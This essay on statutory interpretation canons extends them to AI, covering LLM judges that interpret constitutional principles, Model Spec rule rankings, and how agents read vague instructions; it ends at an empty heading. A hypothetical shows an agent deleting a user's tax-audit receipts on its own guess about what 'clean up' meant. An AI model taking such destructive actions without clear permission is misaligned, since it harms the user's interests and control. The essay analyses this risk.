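The rule against superfluities is harder to classify. Lawyers recognize it, but judges who set it aside usually give a factual reason, as Justice Thomas did in the case about undelivered mail when he observed that Congress routinely uses overlapping terms. Courts would hear an insanity defense, by contrast, even if Congress routinely forgot about insanity when writing criminal statutes. If judges treat the rule as a generalization about how Congress writes, it is a canon of language, and the survey is evidence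 against it.

A philosophical objection to the theory is that the unwritten rules in Baude and Sachs's examples rest on different kinds of fact, and that few of them are part of the law. Baude and Sachs explain that an ambulance may enter a park where vehicles are banned because the common law excuses officials who are doing their duty. But a gatekeeper who had never heard of that defense would also let the ambulance in, because saving a life matters more than keeping the park quiet. In other cases, readers narrow a rule because of its context, as when children assume that a limit on ice cream at lunch does not apply at home. A judge who reaches a result for moral reasons, or because the context makes it obvious, may cite a canon that did not affect the result.

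This objection reduces the number of canons that the theory can explain, but it can still explain some. For example, neither morality nor context explains why repealing a repeal revived the old law in 1870 but not in 1872.

The objection that judges do not treat interpretive method as binding is more serious. Baude and Sachs answer that unwritten rules stay in force even when lawyers partly disagree about them. The defense of duress is one such rule. In 2006 the justices wrote four opinions about who has to prove it, and nobody concluded that it was not law. But a trial judge who refused even to consider duress would expect a higher court to reverse her. A judge who ignores a canon runs much less risk of reversal if her reading of the statute is acceptable.

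Courts can treat interpretive method as binding. In 1993 Oregon's highest court set out a fixed order of steps for reading statutes, and it followed them as precedent for sixteen years. The U.S. Supreme Court has adopted nothing so general, though it has come closer to treating some individual rules as binding, such as the presumption against extraterritoriality. So the claim that a canon is law has to be defended one canon at a time, and it is most plausible where courts would regard ignoring the canon as a legal error.

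### Whether the survey measured the right thing

Manning responds to the survey differently, arguing that it cannot show what Congress intended because Congress had no single intention. Hundreds of members vote for a bill for different reasons, and most have no view on the hard questions that later reach a court. Manning points out that purposivists and several other schools have long agreed with textualists on this, though they disagree about what judges should do as a result.

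Manning argues that anyone who attributes a decision to Congress must first settle what counts as its decision, and that data about staff cannot settle this. The survey suggests that members learn about a bill more from the committee report than from the text, yet they choose to vote on the text. Baude and Sachs compare this to two chief executives who work out a deal on a napkin and then have lawyers write a formal contract. The napkin may show what the executives cared about, but contract law generally gives force to the final document, and a survey showing that most executives negotiate on napkins would not change that.

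Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees that legislative intent is a fiction but argues that judges cannot do without it. A 1973 law requires the President to withdraw armed forces from hostilities within sixty days unless Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, and nobody thinks that declaration satisfies the exception. Readers know this because they understand that Congress was trying to limit the President's power to fight without its approval.

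Doerfler thinks congressional intent is a fiction because members of Congress have not agreed to treat a bill's sponsors or drafters as speaking for them. The number of members is not enough to rule out intent. A corporation also has many members, and it can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of them have never heard of, because they have agreed to leave such decisions to its chief lawyer. For statutes, Doerfler proposes that readers pretend one ordinary author wrote the whole text and ask what that author would have been trying to do.

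The imaginary author's assumptions depend on the audience, because people in any conversation rely on information that both sides have. Doerfler argues that Congress addresses citizens, agencies and courts, who do not know which committee wrote a section or how its staff use words. On this view, a judge who studies such details is eavesdropping on a conversation among legislators. If she looks beyond the official texts, she has as much reason to read newspaper reports and public speeches, which citizens are more likely to have seen.

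Doerfler's approach gives a good reason not to reject a canon merely because drafters do not follow it, but it does not show that the canon is right. An author addressing citizens could not expect them to apply the whole code rule, for example. The approach supports canons that match ordinary reading. The others need another defense, such as Baude and Sachs's claim that they are law.

Gluck and Bressman can answer the charge that they studied the wrong thing by pointing out that judges justify canons with claims about Congress. This is a strong answer, and Baude and Sachs largely concede it. They think judges should stop suggesting that real legislators knew the canons, because only Congress as a legal abstraction "knew" them. Both pairs therefore reject the courts' usual explanation for many canons, but they disagree about whether judges can keep using the canons without it.

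### Two Supreme Court cases from 2026

The justices argued about much the same question in two cases in 2026. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided in February, six justices held that a 1977 emergency powers law did not authorize President Trump's tariffs. The law lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign goods. Jackson, writing alone, thought the committee reports made the case easy because they described a power to freeze or control foreign-owned property. She cited Gluck and Bressman's survey to support her use of the reports but did not use its findings about canons.

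Barrett also wrote separately in the tariff case, to answer Gorsuch, who regards the major questions doctrine as a clear statement rule. He supported this view with federal cases from around 1900, state cases and old principles of corporate law. This is the right kind of evidence under Baude and Sachs's test, because it bears on whether lawyers have long accepted the rule. Barrett replied that the old federal cases only tried to work out what particular statutes communicated, and that Gorsuch was proposing "something new". She would keep the strong canons that courts already have but doubts that judges have the authority to add more. Neither justice's argument depended on what the drafters in 1977 knew.

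Barrett answered Jackson in June in the Supreme Court's *FS Credit* decision, where Jackson again relied on committee reports. Barrett wrote that this approach depended on the "fictional premise" that hundreds of legislators shared one private view of how the statute should apply. This is close to Manning's objection. Jackson found the criticism hard to take seriously and replied, in a passage quoted by Reason, that the Court routinely speculates about what Congress must have wanted. Her examples included the major questions part of the tariff decision, which appealed to a "practical understanding of legislative intent".

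Barrett had joined that part of the decision. She can answer that "intent" there means only what a reasonable reader would gather from the text and its context. But if a court defends a canon by describing how Congress ordinarily delegates power, evidence about how Congress behaves is relevant to that defense.

### Defaults from the drafters' own manuals

Courts could avoid much of the mismatch between canons and drafting practice by taking their default rules from drafters. The House and Senate Offices of Legislative Counsel have written manuals for people who draft bills, but much of the content is about fonts, headings and layout. By Ard's count, half of the Senate manual's 80 pages and 45 of the House manual's 64 pages contain no advice on substance.

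Some of the layout rules have mattered in court. *Koons Buick Pontiac GMC v. Nigh* (2004) concerned a consumer credit law that capped damages for "liability under this subparagraph". The cap appeared in clause (ii), but Bradley Nigh had sued a car dealer under clause (i). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg used the manuals to show that drafters divide a subparagraph into clauses, so a cap on the subparagraph covered both. Nigh's award fell from more than $24,000 to $1,000. The manuals are probably most reliable on such questions, because lobbyists rarely care whether a unit of text is a clause or a subparagraph.

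*Carr v. United States* (2010) was more difficult. Thomas Carr, a convicted sex offender, had moved from Alabama to Indiana and failed to register there. In 2006, after his move, Congress made it a crime for someone in his position to fail to register if he "travels" between states. At oral argument, Justice Alito surprised the lawyers by asking about the drafting manuals, which neither side had mentioned in its briefs. Under the Senate manual, a provision "speaks as of any date on which it is read". Alito reasoned in dissent that if the law is read as of the date of Carr's original conviction, his later move lies in the future, so the present tense can cover it.

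The majority held that the law did not cover travel before 2006. It relied partly on the Dictionary Act, under which the present tense includes the future, and inferred from this that the present tense generally excludes the past. The majority thus gave an enacted rule more weight than an office manual, although the rule supported its reading only with that added inference. Alito denied wanting to turn the manuals' conventions into defaults.

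Ard argues that textualists should accept the manuals as evidence of context. A lobbyist can plant a misleading sentence in a committee report, but the lawyers who wrote general advice about verb tenses could not have known which side it would help years later. Ard also hoped that the manuals would answer critics who say that Congress does not know the canons. The manuals do show that the professional drafting offices know several canons. For example, the Senate manual includes a warning that courts presume "every word is there for a reason".

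However, drafting manuals are poor evidence of what drafters actually write. Gluck and Bressman began their interviews the year after Ard's article appeared, and drafters said they add redundant words on purpose. A judge who relied on the manual would have to assume that the drafter had obeyed it, which is in doubt. The manuals were also hard for the public to find. Ard's catalog search in March 2010 found the Senate manual in only three libraries, two of them court libraries. Ard thinks wider circulation would solve this problem, and it probably would, but neither chamber has voted to give the manuals legal force.

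Congress can enact a default rule if it wants courts to follow one. Shobe found in *Congressional Rules of Interpretation* (2022) that Congress has long done so one statute at a time, and more often in recent decades, though judges and scholars had mostly overlooked the practice. Under a 1945 law, for example, federal statutes generally do not displace state insurance law unless they specifically relate to insurance. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 named a single memorandum as the only legislative history that courts could use on one disputed issue. Congress has voted on such rules, and drafters can fit them to the subject. But each one takes effort to negotiate, and Congress cannot write one for a question it does not foresee.

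### States that abolished lenity

If canons are unwritten law, a legislature should be able to abolish them. Several states have tried to abolish lenity. California's Penal Code of 1872 provides that the common law rule of strict construction "has no application to this Code" and that courts are instead to read its provisions according to "the fair import of their terms".

Nearly a century later, California prosecutors charged a man with murder after he attacked his pregnant former wife and caused a stillbirth. The code defined murder as the unlawful killing of "a human being". In *Keeler v. Superior Court* (1970), the California Supreme Court held that this did not include a fetus, even one that could have survived outside the womb. It said that state policy was to read a criminal statute as favorably to the defendant as its language reasonably permitted, which sounds very much like the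 rule the legislature had abolished. The legislature added "or a fetus" to the definition the same year.

Baude and Sachs's theory seems to imply that the court applied a rule that was no longer law, though they allow an exception if the constitution protects an unwritten rule from repeal. The court did say that convicting Keeler would have violated due process, because he had no fair warning that the murder law covered what he did. If the warning was inadequate, that is a sound reason to acquit him. But it does not justify lenity in other kinds of unclear cases, such as a dispute about how to count a burglar's old convictions.

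A better defense of the California courts is that the code abolished strict construction without specifying what a judge should do when the fair import of the words still leaves her unable to choose between readings. A tie-breaking rule can apply then without contradicting the code. In *People v. Avery* (2002), the California Supreme Court limited lenity to cases where two reasonable readings are about equally strong. This fits the code much better than the broad statement in *Keeler* does, and it leaves the accused some protection.

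A defender of *Keeler* might instead argue that lenity became law again because judges went on accepting it. Baude and Sachs say that a legal canon depends on the practices of the people in the legal system, possibly including judges, so their theory does not clearly rule this out. But they also answer worries about judicial power by saying that a legislature can displace any canon it dislikes. That answer fails if judges can restore a canon by continuing to use it. A California drafter who checked the code in 1969 would have been wrong to rely on the rule of interpretation she found there, even though it had been enacted nearly a century earlier.

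## An experiment that gave canons to AI judges

A court decides a case once, so nobody can check how the same judges would have ruled under a different canon. Researchers can make that comparison with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by having a model judge the same case repeatedly under different instructions. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave five models canons adapted from Scalia and Garner's *Reading Law* and measured whether the models then agreed more often.

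### How models come to judge answers

The study starts from constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write principles in ordinary language. During training, a model criticizes and revises draft answers using a randomly chosen principle. A model then compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that better follows a principle. Further training makes the final model more likely to give answers like the chosen ones.

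The finished system therefore learns each principle as the judging model interpreted it. If one judge counts hurt feelings as "harm" and another counts only physical injury, they will train different systems from the same text. He and his colleagues point out that courts have appeals and precedent to limit such differences, while AI training has nothing comparable.

The experiment used 56 principles from the constitution Anthropic published in 2023, rewritten from comparisons into commands. For example, an instruction to choose the answer that "most supports and encourages freedom" became a rule that every answer "must support and encourage freedom". The judges were five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two were from Alibaba's Qwen family, two from Google's Gemma family and one from Meta's Llama family. Each judge read a real exchange between a user and a chatbot and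 decided, yes or no, whether the chatbot's answer complied with one rule. The judges applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations, and then the five most disputed rules to 5,000.

For those five rules, each judge worked under thirteen conditions, one with no guidance on interpretation and twelve in which it had to follow a particular strategy. Under "Narrow", which resembles textualism, the judge had to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. Under "Broad", which resembles purposivism, it had to ask what a reasonable designer of the rule would have wanted. The other ten strategies are adapted from individual canons, such as "Surplus Meaning" from the rule against superfluities and "Negative Implication" from *expressio unius*.

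### Measuring disagreement

The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, a quantity from information theory that is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when answers are evenly split. If a share *p* of the judges answer yes, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

With five judges, only three scores are possible: 0 bits for a 5–0 vote, about 0.72 for a 4–1 vote, and about 0.97 for a 3–2 vote. A canon that reduces the dissenters from two to one therefore lowers the score by only about 0.25 bits, compared with 0.72 for a canon that eliminates a lone dissent. The researchers averaged the scores over all the conversations.

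Without guidance, the judges often disagreed. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. They agreed least on a rule that an answer must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality, recognition, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination". They were unanimous on it in only 6% of conversations. The average entropy of their verdicts on this rule was 0.81 bits, which implies that they split 3–2 about half the time.

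Suppose a user asks how to add up a spreadsheet column and gets a correct answer that does not mention equality. One judge may think the answer breaks the rule because it recognizes no rights, and another may think it complies because it denies nobody's rights. Anthropic's original wording would not have raised this question, because a judge comparing two answers does not have to decide whether failing to mention equality breaks the rule. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from rewriting the comparisons as commands, and the figure of 20 rules may overstate how unclear the principles were in their original use.

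He and colleagues also tested how the models read rules by default. They took conversations in which the Narrow and Broad instructions led a model to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict the model reached without either instruction. All five models leaned toward Broad, but to different degrees and not on every rule. Broad readings dominated completely for a rule about minimizing existential risks to humanity, while most models leaned toward Narrow on a rule against offending non-Western cultural traditions. A judge without instructions is therefore not neutral. It tends to reach the same verdicts as a purposivist, although this does not prove that it reasoned about anyone's purpose.

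### What the canons changed

The table gives average entropy for the five most disputed rules. The margins of error are 0.02 or 0.03 bits.

| An answer must ... | No guidance | Lowest under any strategy | Highest under any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (Negative Implication) | 0.79 (Narrow) |
| show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (Surplus Meaning) | 0.71 (three strategies tied) |
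| show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (Negative Implication) | 0.67 (Omitted Case) |
| minimize unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (Broad and Harmonization) | 0.55 (Negative Implication) |
| show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 (Harmonization) | 0.57 (Consistent Usage) |

A judge applying Harmonization reads the parts of a rule as compatible, and one applying Omitted Case does not extend a rule to situations its words do not cover. On three of the five rules, the judges disagreed most when they had no guidance. On the other two, only one or two strategies produced more disagreement than no guidance did, and only slightly more.

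This is fairly good evidence that a shared instruction helps on rules like these, but weaker evidence that the canons themselves are responsible. The prompts containing a strategy also included a warning that many rules are ambiguous and that a judge must resolve the ambiguity, and the prompt without guidance lacked this warning. A fairer comparison would have included it in both kinds of prompt.

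It is also odd that Negative Implication did so well on the rule about flexibility and human control. That canon treats a list as complete, and this rule contains nothing much like a list. Perhaps the instruction made all the judges stricter, or all of them more lenient. Entropy can't distinguish this from a better understanding of the rule, because five judges who answered "no" to everything would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score.

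No strategy worked best for every rule. Negative Implication produced the least disagreement on two rules and the most of any strategy on a third. He and colleagues also compared the disagreement each strategy removed from disputed conversations with the disagreement it introduced where the judges had been unanimous, giving the two groups equal weight. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only Surplus Meaning removed more than it introduced by this measure. Every strategy still lowered the overall average disagreement for that rule, which was possible because the judges had been unanimous in only 14% of the conversations.

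The researchers conclude that developers should choose a strategy for each rule separately. That may be the best way to reduce disagreement, but it makes the strategies less useful as conventions. A writer can learn that judges always treat lists as complete, but she is much less likely to remember which of twelve canons applies to each of 56 rules.

### Why fewer strategies can mean more disagreement

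He and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect canons to help. They argue that limiting interpreters to fewer strategies cannot increase entropy, because it leaves fewer readings to draw from.

Restricting which strategies interpreters may use can increase their disagreement. Suppose ten interpreters, each with a different strategy, split 8–2 on whether an answer breaks a rule. The entropy of their verdicts is 0.72 bits. If the developer forbids six of the strategies that led to the majority view, the remaining four interpreters split 2–2 and the entropy rises to 1 bit, the highest possible for a yes-or-no question. A restriction guarantees agreement only if all the strategies it still allows lead to the same verdict.

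Limiting judges to a single strategy may not produce agreement. In the experiment, all five judges received the same strategy at the same time and still disagreed because they applied it differently. The justices in *Konan* similarly divided over the undelivered mail even though both sides knew the rule against superfluities. The researchers acknowledge that models may not follow a strategy correctly and that not every strategy reduced disagreement. They claim only that canons should narrow the range of readings on average.

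### Agreement and accuracy

Judges can agree and still be wrong about what the writer meant. Suppose a developer writes that answers "must respect everyone's privacy" because she doesn't want a chatbot to reveal home addresses. A user asks how a senator voted on a bill, and the chatbot answers correctly. If all five judges rule against the answer because it concerns a named person, their entropy is zero, but the developer would disagree with all five. If four rule against it and one approves, the score is worse even though one judge is now right. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks when four of the five judges come from two families of models, which may share mistakes.

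To measure accuracy, the researchers would have needed the people who wrote the principles to judge a sample of the conversations, a step comparable to Gluck and Bressman's interviews with congressional drafters. Without those judgments, the experiment can't support the predictive justification for any canon. The Broad strategy doesn't supply them, because it only tells a model to imagine what a reasonable designer would have wanted.

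The study offers more support for the conventional justification, which needs readers to apply a canon consistently. It suggests that giving several readers the same canon often makes their verdicts more consistent, though far from uniform. But a convention is useful only if writers also know the canon and can opt out of it, and the experiment tested neither. Anthropic published its principles two years before the researchers chose their strategies, and nobody redrafted a principle with a particular canon in mind.

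To test directly whether a canon works as a convention, researchers could tell one group of writers which canon the judges will apply, leave a second group uninformed, and ask both to write rules for the same purposes. If the canon does work this way, the judges' verdicts should match the informed writers' wishes more often. A shared misreading would then do less harm, since the developer who saw what happened to the senator's voting record could add an exception for public information.

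### Rewriting the rules instead

The second method in He and colleagues changes the text of a rule and keeps the judges the same. This resembles the advice to write "medical service providers, including hospitals", which is clear whichever canon a court prefers. A small model proposed new versions of the rule, and a larger model judged conversations under each of the twelve strategies to represent twelve interpreters. The aim was to find a version that all twelve would apply the same way.

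The researchers tried this on the five rules that most divided the twelve interpreters, which were not the same five that most divided the different models. On 5,000 conversations held out for testing, the best revisions almost eliminated disagreement. Entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033 bits for a rule about minimizing "overall threats to humanity" and from 0.265 to 0.027 bits for a rule about torture and slavery.

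The revised rule on torture shows how a text can become clearer by requiring less. The original required an answer to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revision only requires that it not "promote or condone" it. An answer about spreadsheets plainly satisfies the revision but arguably not the original. Seven people scored the revisions from −1 (the meaning had changed significantly) to 1 (the meaning was mostly the same), and gave this one an average of 0.43. Most of them thought it kept the original meaning, but a developer who wanted chatbots to speak out against torture would disagree.

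One method of producing revisions failed badly. It prompted the small model with difficult conversations, kept whichever proposal produced the least disagreement, and repeated the process. It turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks for humanity into a requirement that every answer include an original "song or rhyme" promoting positive behavior. The seven reviewers gave this revision an average score of −0.86. The researchers got better results by training the small model with rewards for agreement and for staying close to the original wording. They still recommend that people review the final text.

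The study appeared in the journal *PNAS* in July 2026, as part of a special feature. *At the boundary*, the feature's introduction by Ho, Nyarko and colleagues (2026), lists how to refine rules "without resorting to merely consistency" as one of the field's open questions.

### Newer judges

The five judges were modest models even in 2025, but stronger ones also disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues asked three leading models of the time to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Each judge was given the spec's full text. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different readings of the principles. The researchers designed the test questions to set values against each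 other, so agreement on everyday questions is probably higher.

Some disagreement between models is noise that no canon would remove. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) found that when two models both judged a principle relevant, they agreed 72.2% of the time on which answer it favored. A single model applying the same principle repeatedly agreed with itself only 80.5% of the time. Less than a third of the disagreement between models is therefore beyond the level of one model's disagreement with itself.

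*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group, tested whether six judges, most of them released in 2026, interpret a rule differently when they are given other rules with it. In one conversation, a tired parent wanted a simple yes or no on giving melatonin to a ten-year-old, and the chatbot called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. When given only the rule against giving regulated advice, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the answer broke it. When given all 57 rules in a simplified Model Spec, it found no violation.

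Nearly all the significant shifts were in this lenient direction. A judge's verdict on the whole set conflicted with its separate verdicts in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Part of that rise is arithmetic, because one violation found in a separate check counts as a violation of the whole set. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers on each rule, independently of the others, it would flag a harmless answer on at least one rule 4% of the time with two rules and 68% with 57.

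Leniency is not always a mistake either. Under the whole-text canon, which Liao and colleagues cite, a judge should read each provision in light of the others, so a rule requiring direct answers might properly soften a rule requiring cautious ones. Liao and colleagues object that a model makes such adjustments silently, whereas the law usually settles conflicts through explicit text or an established hierarchy.

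The researchers used the twelve strategies again, but only to create a panel of interpreters within one model, so the study does not show whether a shared canon makes newer models agree with each other. An automated system rewrote the rules with help from the panel. The two best versions added explicit statements about which rules take priority and when exceptions apply, much as a state code of interpretation does. With the same judge, these versions removed the conflict in 17.8% and 21.4% of test conversations and created a new one in 4.0%. But a ranking that makes verdicts consistent may still put the wrong rule first, and the researchers say people must check the rewritten rules before anyone uses them.

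## Instructions to AI systems: predict the writer or keep a fixed convention?

Developers can test and rewrite the rules they train models on before anyone relies on them. Users usually take less care over the short instructions they type to an AI agent, which is a model that can act on files, email and websites. The agent has to settle whatever an instruction leaves open. Its developer can have it either estimate what the particular user wants or read certain words the same way every time.

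### Cleaning up a folder

Suppose an office worker tells an agent, "Clean up the old files in this folder." She hasn't said which files count as old, or whether the agent should delete them or move them elsewhere.

An agent with a predictive default looks for evidence about what the user wants. If the folder holds seven drafts of a report and the final version she sent to a client last year, the agent infers that she has finished with the drafts, so it deletes them. An agent with a conventional default follows a fixed rule, for example that no instruction permits deletion unless it names deletion. Under that rule, the agent moves the drafts to an archive folder, whoever the user is.

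An agent that predicts what the office worker meant gives her what she wanted in one step, while under the convention she has to send a second instruction to delete the drafts. But an accountant might type the same words about a folder of receipts from 2019. The agent reasonably predicts that someone who wants old files cleaned up no longer needs them. It then deletes receipts he needs for a tax audit, which an agent following the convention would have kept.

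The convention can also do harm. A privacy rule requires a recruiter to delete rejected applicants' files after a year. She tells the agent to clean them up, the agent archives them, and she unknowingly breaks the rule. An agent that looked at the folder's name and her company's policy might have worked out that she meant deletion.

The convention is most useful to people who know it. They can write "delete everything here older than a year" when they want files gone and "clean up" when they don't, without having to wonder what the agent will infer from their file names. It is a clear statement rule on a small scale and, like the rule about suits against states, it disadvantages writers who leave their intent unstated because they have never heard of the rule.

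### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how their models should behave, and both documents combine prediction with fixed rules. OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". It treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people want, so they are strong evidence of intent but not the only evidence.

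This resembles purposivism, but OpenAI also warns against taking it too far. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company says that a purely literal model fails people in cases they did not anticipate, while a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made.

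Several of the more specific provisions in OpenAI's Model Spec are conventions. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes one under which preferences that a model infers from context never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports another, that a model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side, and should not infer that wish from what it thinks the person wants to hear. So a model has to wait for a user to ask before it repeats her own politics to her, even if it could predict quite accurately that she would enjoy it.

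The Spec also ranks its rules by how easily they can be overridden. As Mowshowitz explains, only OpenAI can set rules at the highest level, root. Users can override user-level principles, but only explicitly, while context alone can override a guideline. The new version of the Spec moved one principle, that a model should control and communicate its side effects, from root to user level, so users can now waive it. Gluck and Bressman complained that courts have never ranked their canons by how easily they can be overridden.

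In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic leans further toward judgment, generally preferring to cultivate good judgment rather than write rules. It reserves firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes would be very serious, where judgment might be unreliable, or where people would otherwise try to argue the model out of its position. One such rule forbids Claude from helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, whatever the instruction or argument.

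For ordinary requests, the model should read people neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want its content changed. The model should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous and be especially careful before destructive actions.

Anthropic also asks the model to interpret unclear passages in the constitution in the way that makes the document most coherent, taking into account the company's explanations and broader intentions. Critics can object that nobody asked judges to make statutes more coherent than Congress left them, but that objection has little force here because Anthropic did ask. The office worker cleaning up her folder, however, has probably never read the constitution, and she did not choose its rules.

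These documents set out what developers are aiming for, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how models should behave. It used each developer's own models as judges and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Those models are now old, but users of any published convention still risk gaining little from learning a rule because the agent often fails to apply it.

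### What an omission reveals

A convention can change what a reader should infer from silence. If the recruiter knows that the agent deletes files only when told to, her failure to mention deletion is good evidence that she doesn't want it, but it is much weaker evidence if she has never heard of the rule. Before language models could reliably follow ordinary instructions, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied a similar problem in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, with a robot that learned what people wanted by watching them.

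In their example, the robot has to find out whether it may walk on the grass, and watches a person take the pavement. A person who only wants to reach her destination is equally likely to take either route if both are allowed, and keeps to the pavement if the grass is forbidden. A person trying to teach the robot always crosses the grass when she may, to show that it is allowed.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden. If it assumes the person is just walking, seeing her take the pavement raises the probability to two in three (1 ÷ 1.5), because she would always take the pavement if the grass were forbidden and would take it half the time if the grass were allowed. If the robot assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, because she would have included the grass if she had meant to allow it. *Expressio unius* relies on the same reasoning.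 The inference is sound if she is teaching, but if she isn't, it makes the robot much too confident that the grass is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan call people who simply pursue their goal literal, and people who choose their behavior to teach the robot pedagogic. A literal robot assumes that people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that they are teaching. Let *U*(person, robot) measure how well a pair does at a goal they share, with *L* for literal and *P* for pedagogic. They proved that

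*U*(*P*, *P*) ≥ *U*(*P*, *L*) ≥ *U*(*L*, *L*) ≥ *U*(*L*, *P*)

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because teaching, as defined in the paper, never makes a literal robot do worse. So a robot that takes a teaching person literally does at least as well as a robot that assumes a person is teaching when they aren't.

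They then tested the simulated robots on data from an earlier experiment by the cognitive scientist Mark Ho and his colleagues. Sixty people had moved through grids of colored tiles, some of which could lower their scores. Some participants earned points only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's score would add to their bonus. The robots used the participants' movements to infer which colors were safe.

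As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of an ordinary walker. Simulations suggested that this variation only partly explained why the pedagogic robot did no better.

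The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and the experiment's numbers shouldn't be applied to chatbots. But courts make the same assumption as the pedagogic robot when they presume that Congress writes with the canons in mind, and the survey of drafters found that it often doesn't. An agent that can't tell whether a user knows a convention should not infer much about her wishes from what she leaves out of her instructions. Under the rule against unrequested deletion, the agent avoids this mistake by treating her silence only as a lack of permission to delete the files, not as evidence that she wants to keep them.

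Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023) later showed, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, that a small error in a model of human behavior can in the worst case lead to an arbitrarily large error about what people want. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the second error grows only in proportion to the first. Milli and Dragan had suggested making robots easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate theories about their teachers. They thought simpler robots might be better for this reason, and fixed conventions have the same appeal.

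### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often language models do something a writer wants but has not requested. They studied three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and compiled 20 plausible requirements for each, such as warning travelers about the weather. In the main experiment, they stated 10 of these in each prompt and used automated checks to test whether the answers met the other 10.

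The three models met 41.1% of the unstated requirements at least 98% of the time. They met 70.7% of format requirements that consistently, but only 22.9% of requirements that apply in particular circumstances. Whether to delete old receipts is a question of the second kind because it depends on facts the instruction leaves out, such as a coming audit.

The models also guessed 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts. Developers apparently write down many things that a model would do anyway, much as congressional drafters add "hospitals" to a term that already includes them. An agent that applied the rule against superfluities to such a prompt would look for extra meaning in redundant instructions.

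Prediction was less dependable when a developer replaced one version of a model with another. After updates, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce answers that were easy to skim. A travel company that relied on such answers without asking for them could find its service worse even if its prompt hadn't changed. Drafters who relied on *Chevron* could at least point to a published decision, but nobody had promised the company that the model would keep answering this way.

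Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt includes many of them, which limits the obvious remedy of stating every one. The models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average. When a prompt included nineteen, GPT-4o followed 85.0% of them and Meta's smaller Llama 3.3 followed 79.7%. Yang and colleagues got better results from software that selected which requirements to state and left out those the model already met. That selection has to be repeated for each new model.

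All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones can surely guess more unstated requirements and follow longer lists. The shifts between versions may be harder to eliminate. Two capable models can make different sensible guesses about what "clean up" means, and a developer who never wrote the requirement down is unlikely to test for it.

### How long a convention takes to pay off

Yang and colleagues point out that missing requirements matter less to people writing one-off prompts than to developers. A one-off prompt succeeds if the user eventually gets a satisfactory answer, while a developer's prompt has to work for many people in many situations. Developers and frequent users also have more opportunity to learn a convention.

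An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a predictive agent misreads 20% of a person's unclear instructions. An agent with a fixed convention misreads 45% of her first ten, while she is learning the rule, and 5% after that. After *n* uses, where *n* is at least ten, the expected numbers of errors are

prediction: 0.20*n*

convention: (0.45 × 10) + 0.05(*n* − 10) = 4 + 0.05*n*

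The convention has produced fewer total errors than prediction from the 27th use onward, when 0.15*n* exceeds 4. After 100 uses, the totals are nine errors for the convention and 20 for prediction.

If the developer changes the convention after 20 uses and she has to relearn it, she has had five errors, compared with the four that prediction would have produced. If it changes again 20 uses later, she falls another error behind. The convention never catches up with prediction if the developer always changes it before the 27th use. Nor does it catch up for someone who uses the agent twice a year and stops after a decade, since that is only 20 uses.

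The total number of errors across a service can hide this difference. Suppose 60 people use an agent once each and another 40 use it fifty times each. Prediction produces 412 errors and the convention produces 287, so the developer might reasonably choose the convention. But the convention raises errors among the one-time users from 12 to 27, and those users get no benefit from learning the rule.

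### When mistakes have different costs

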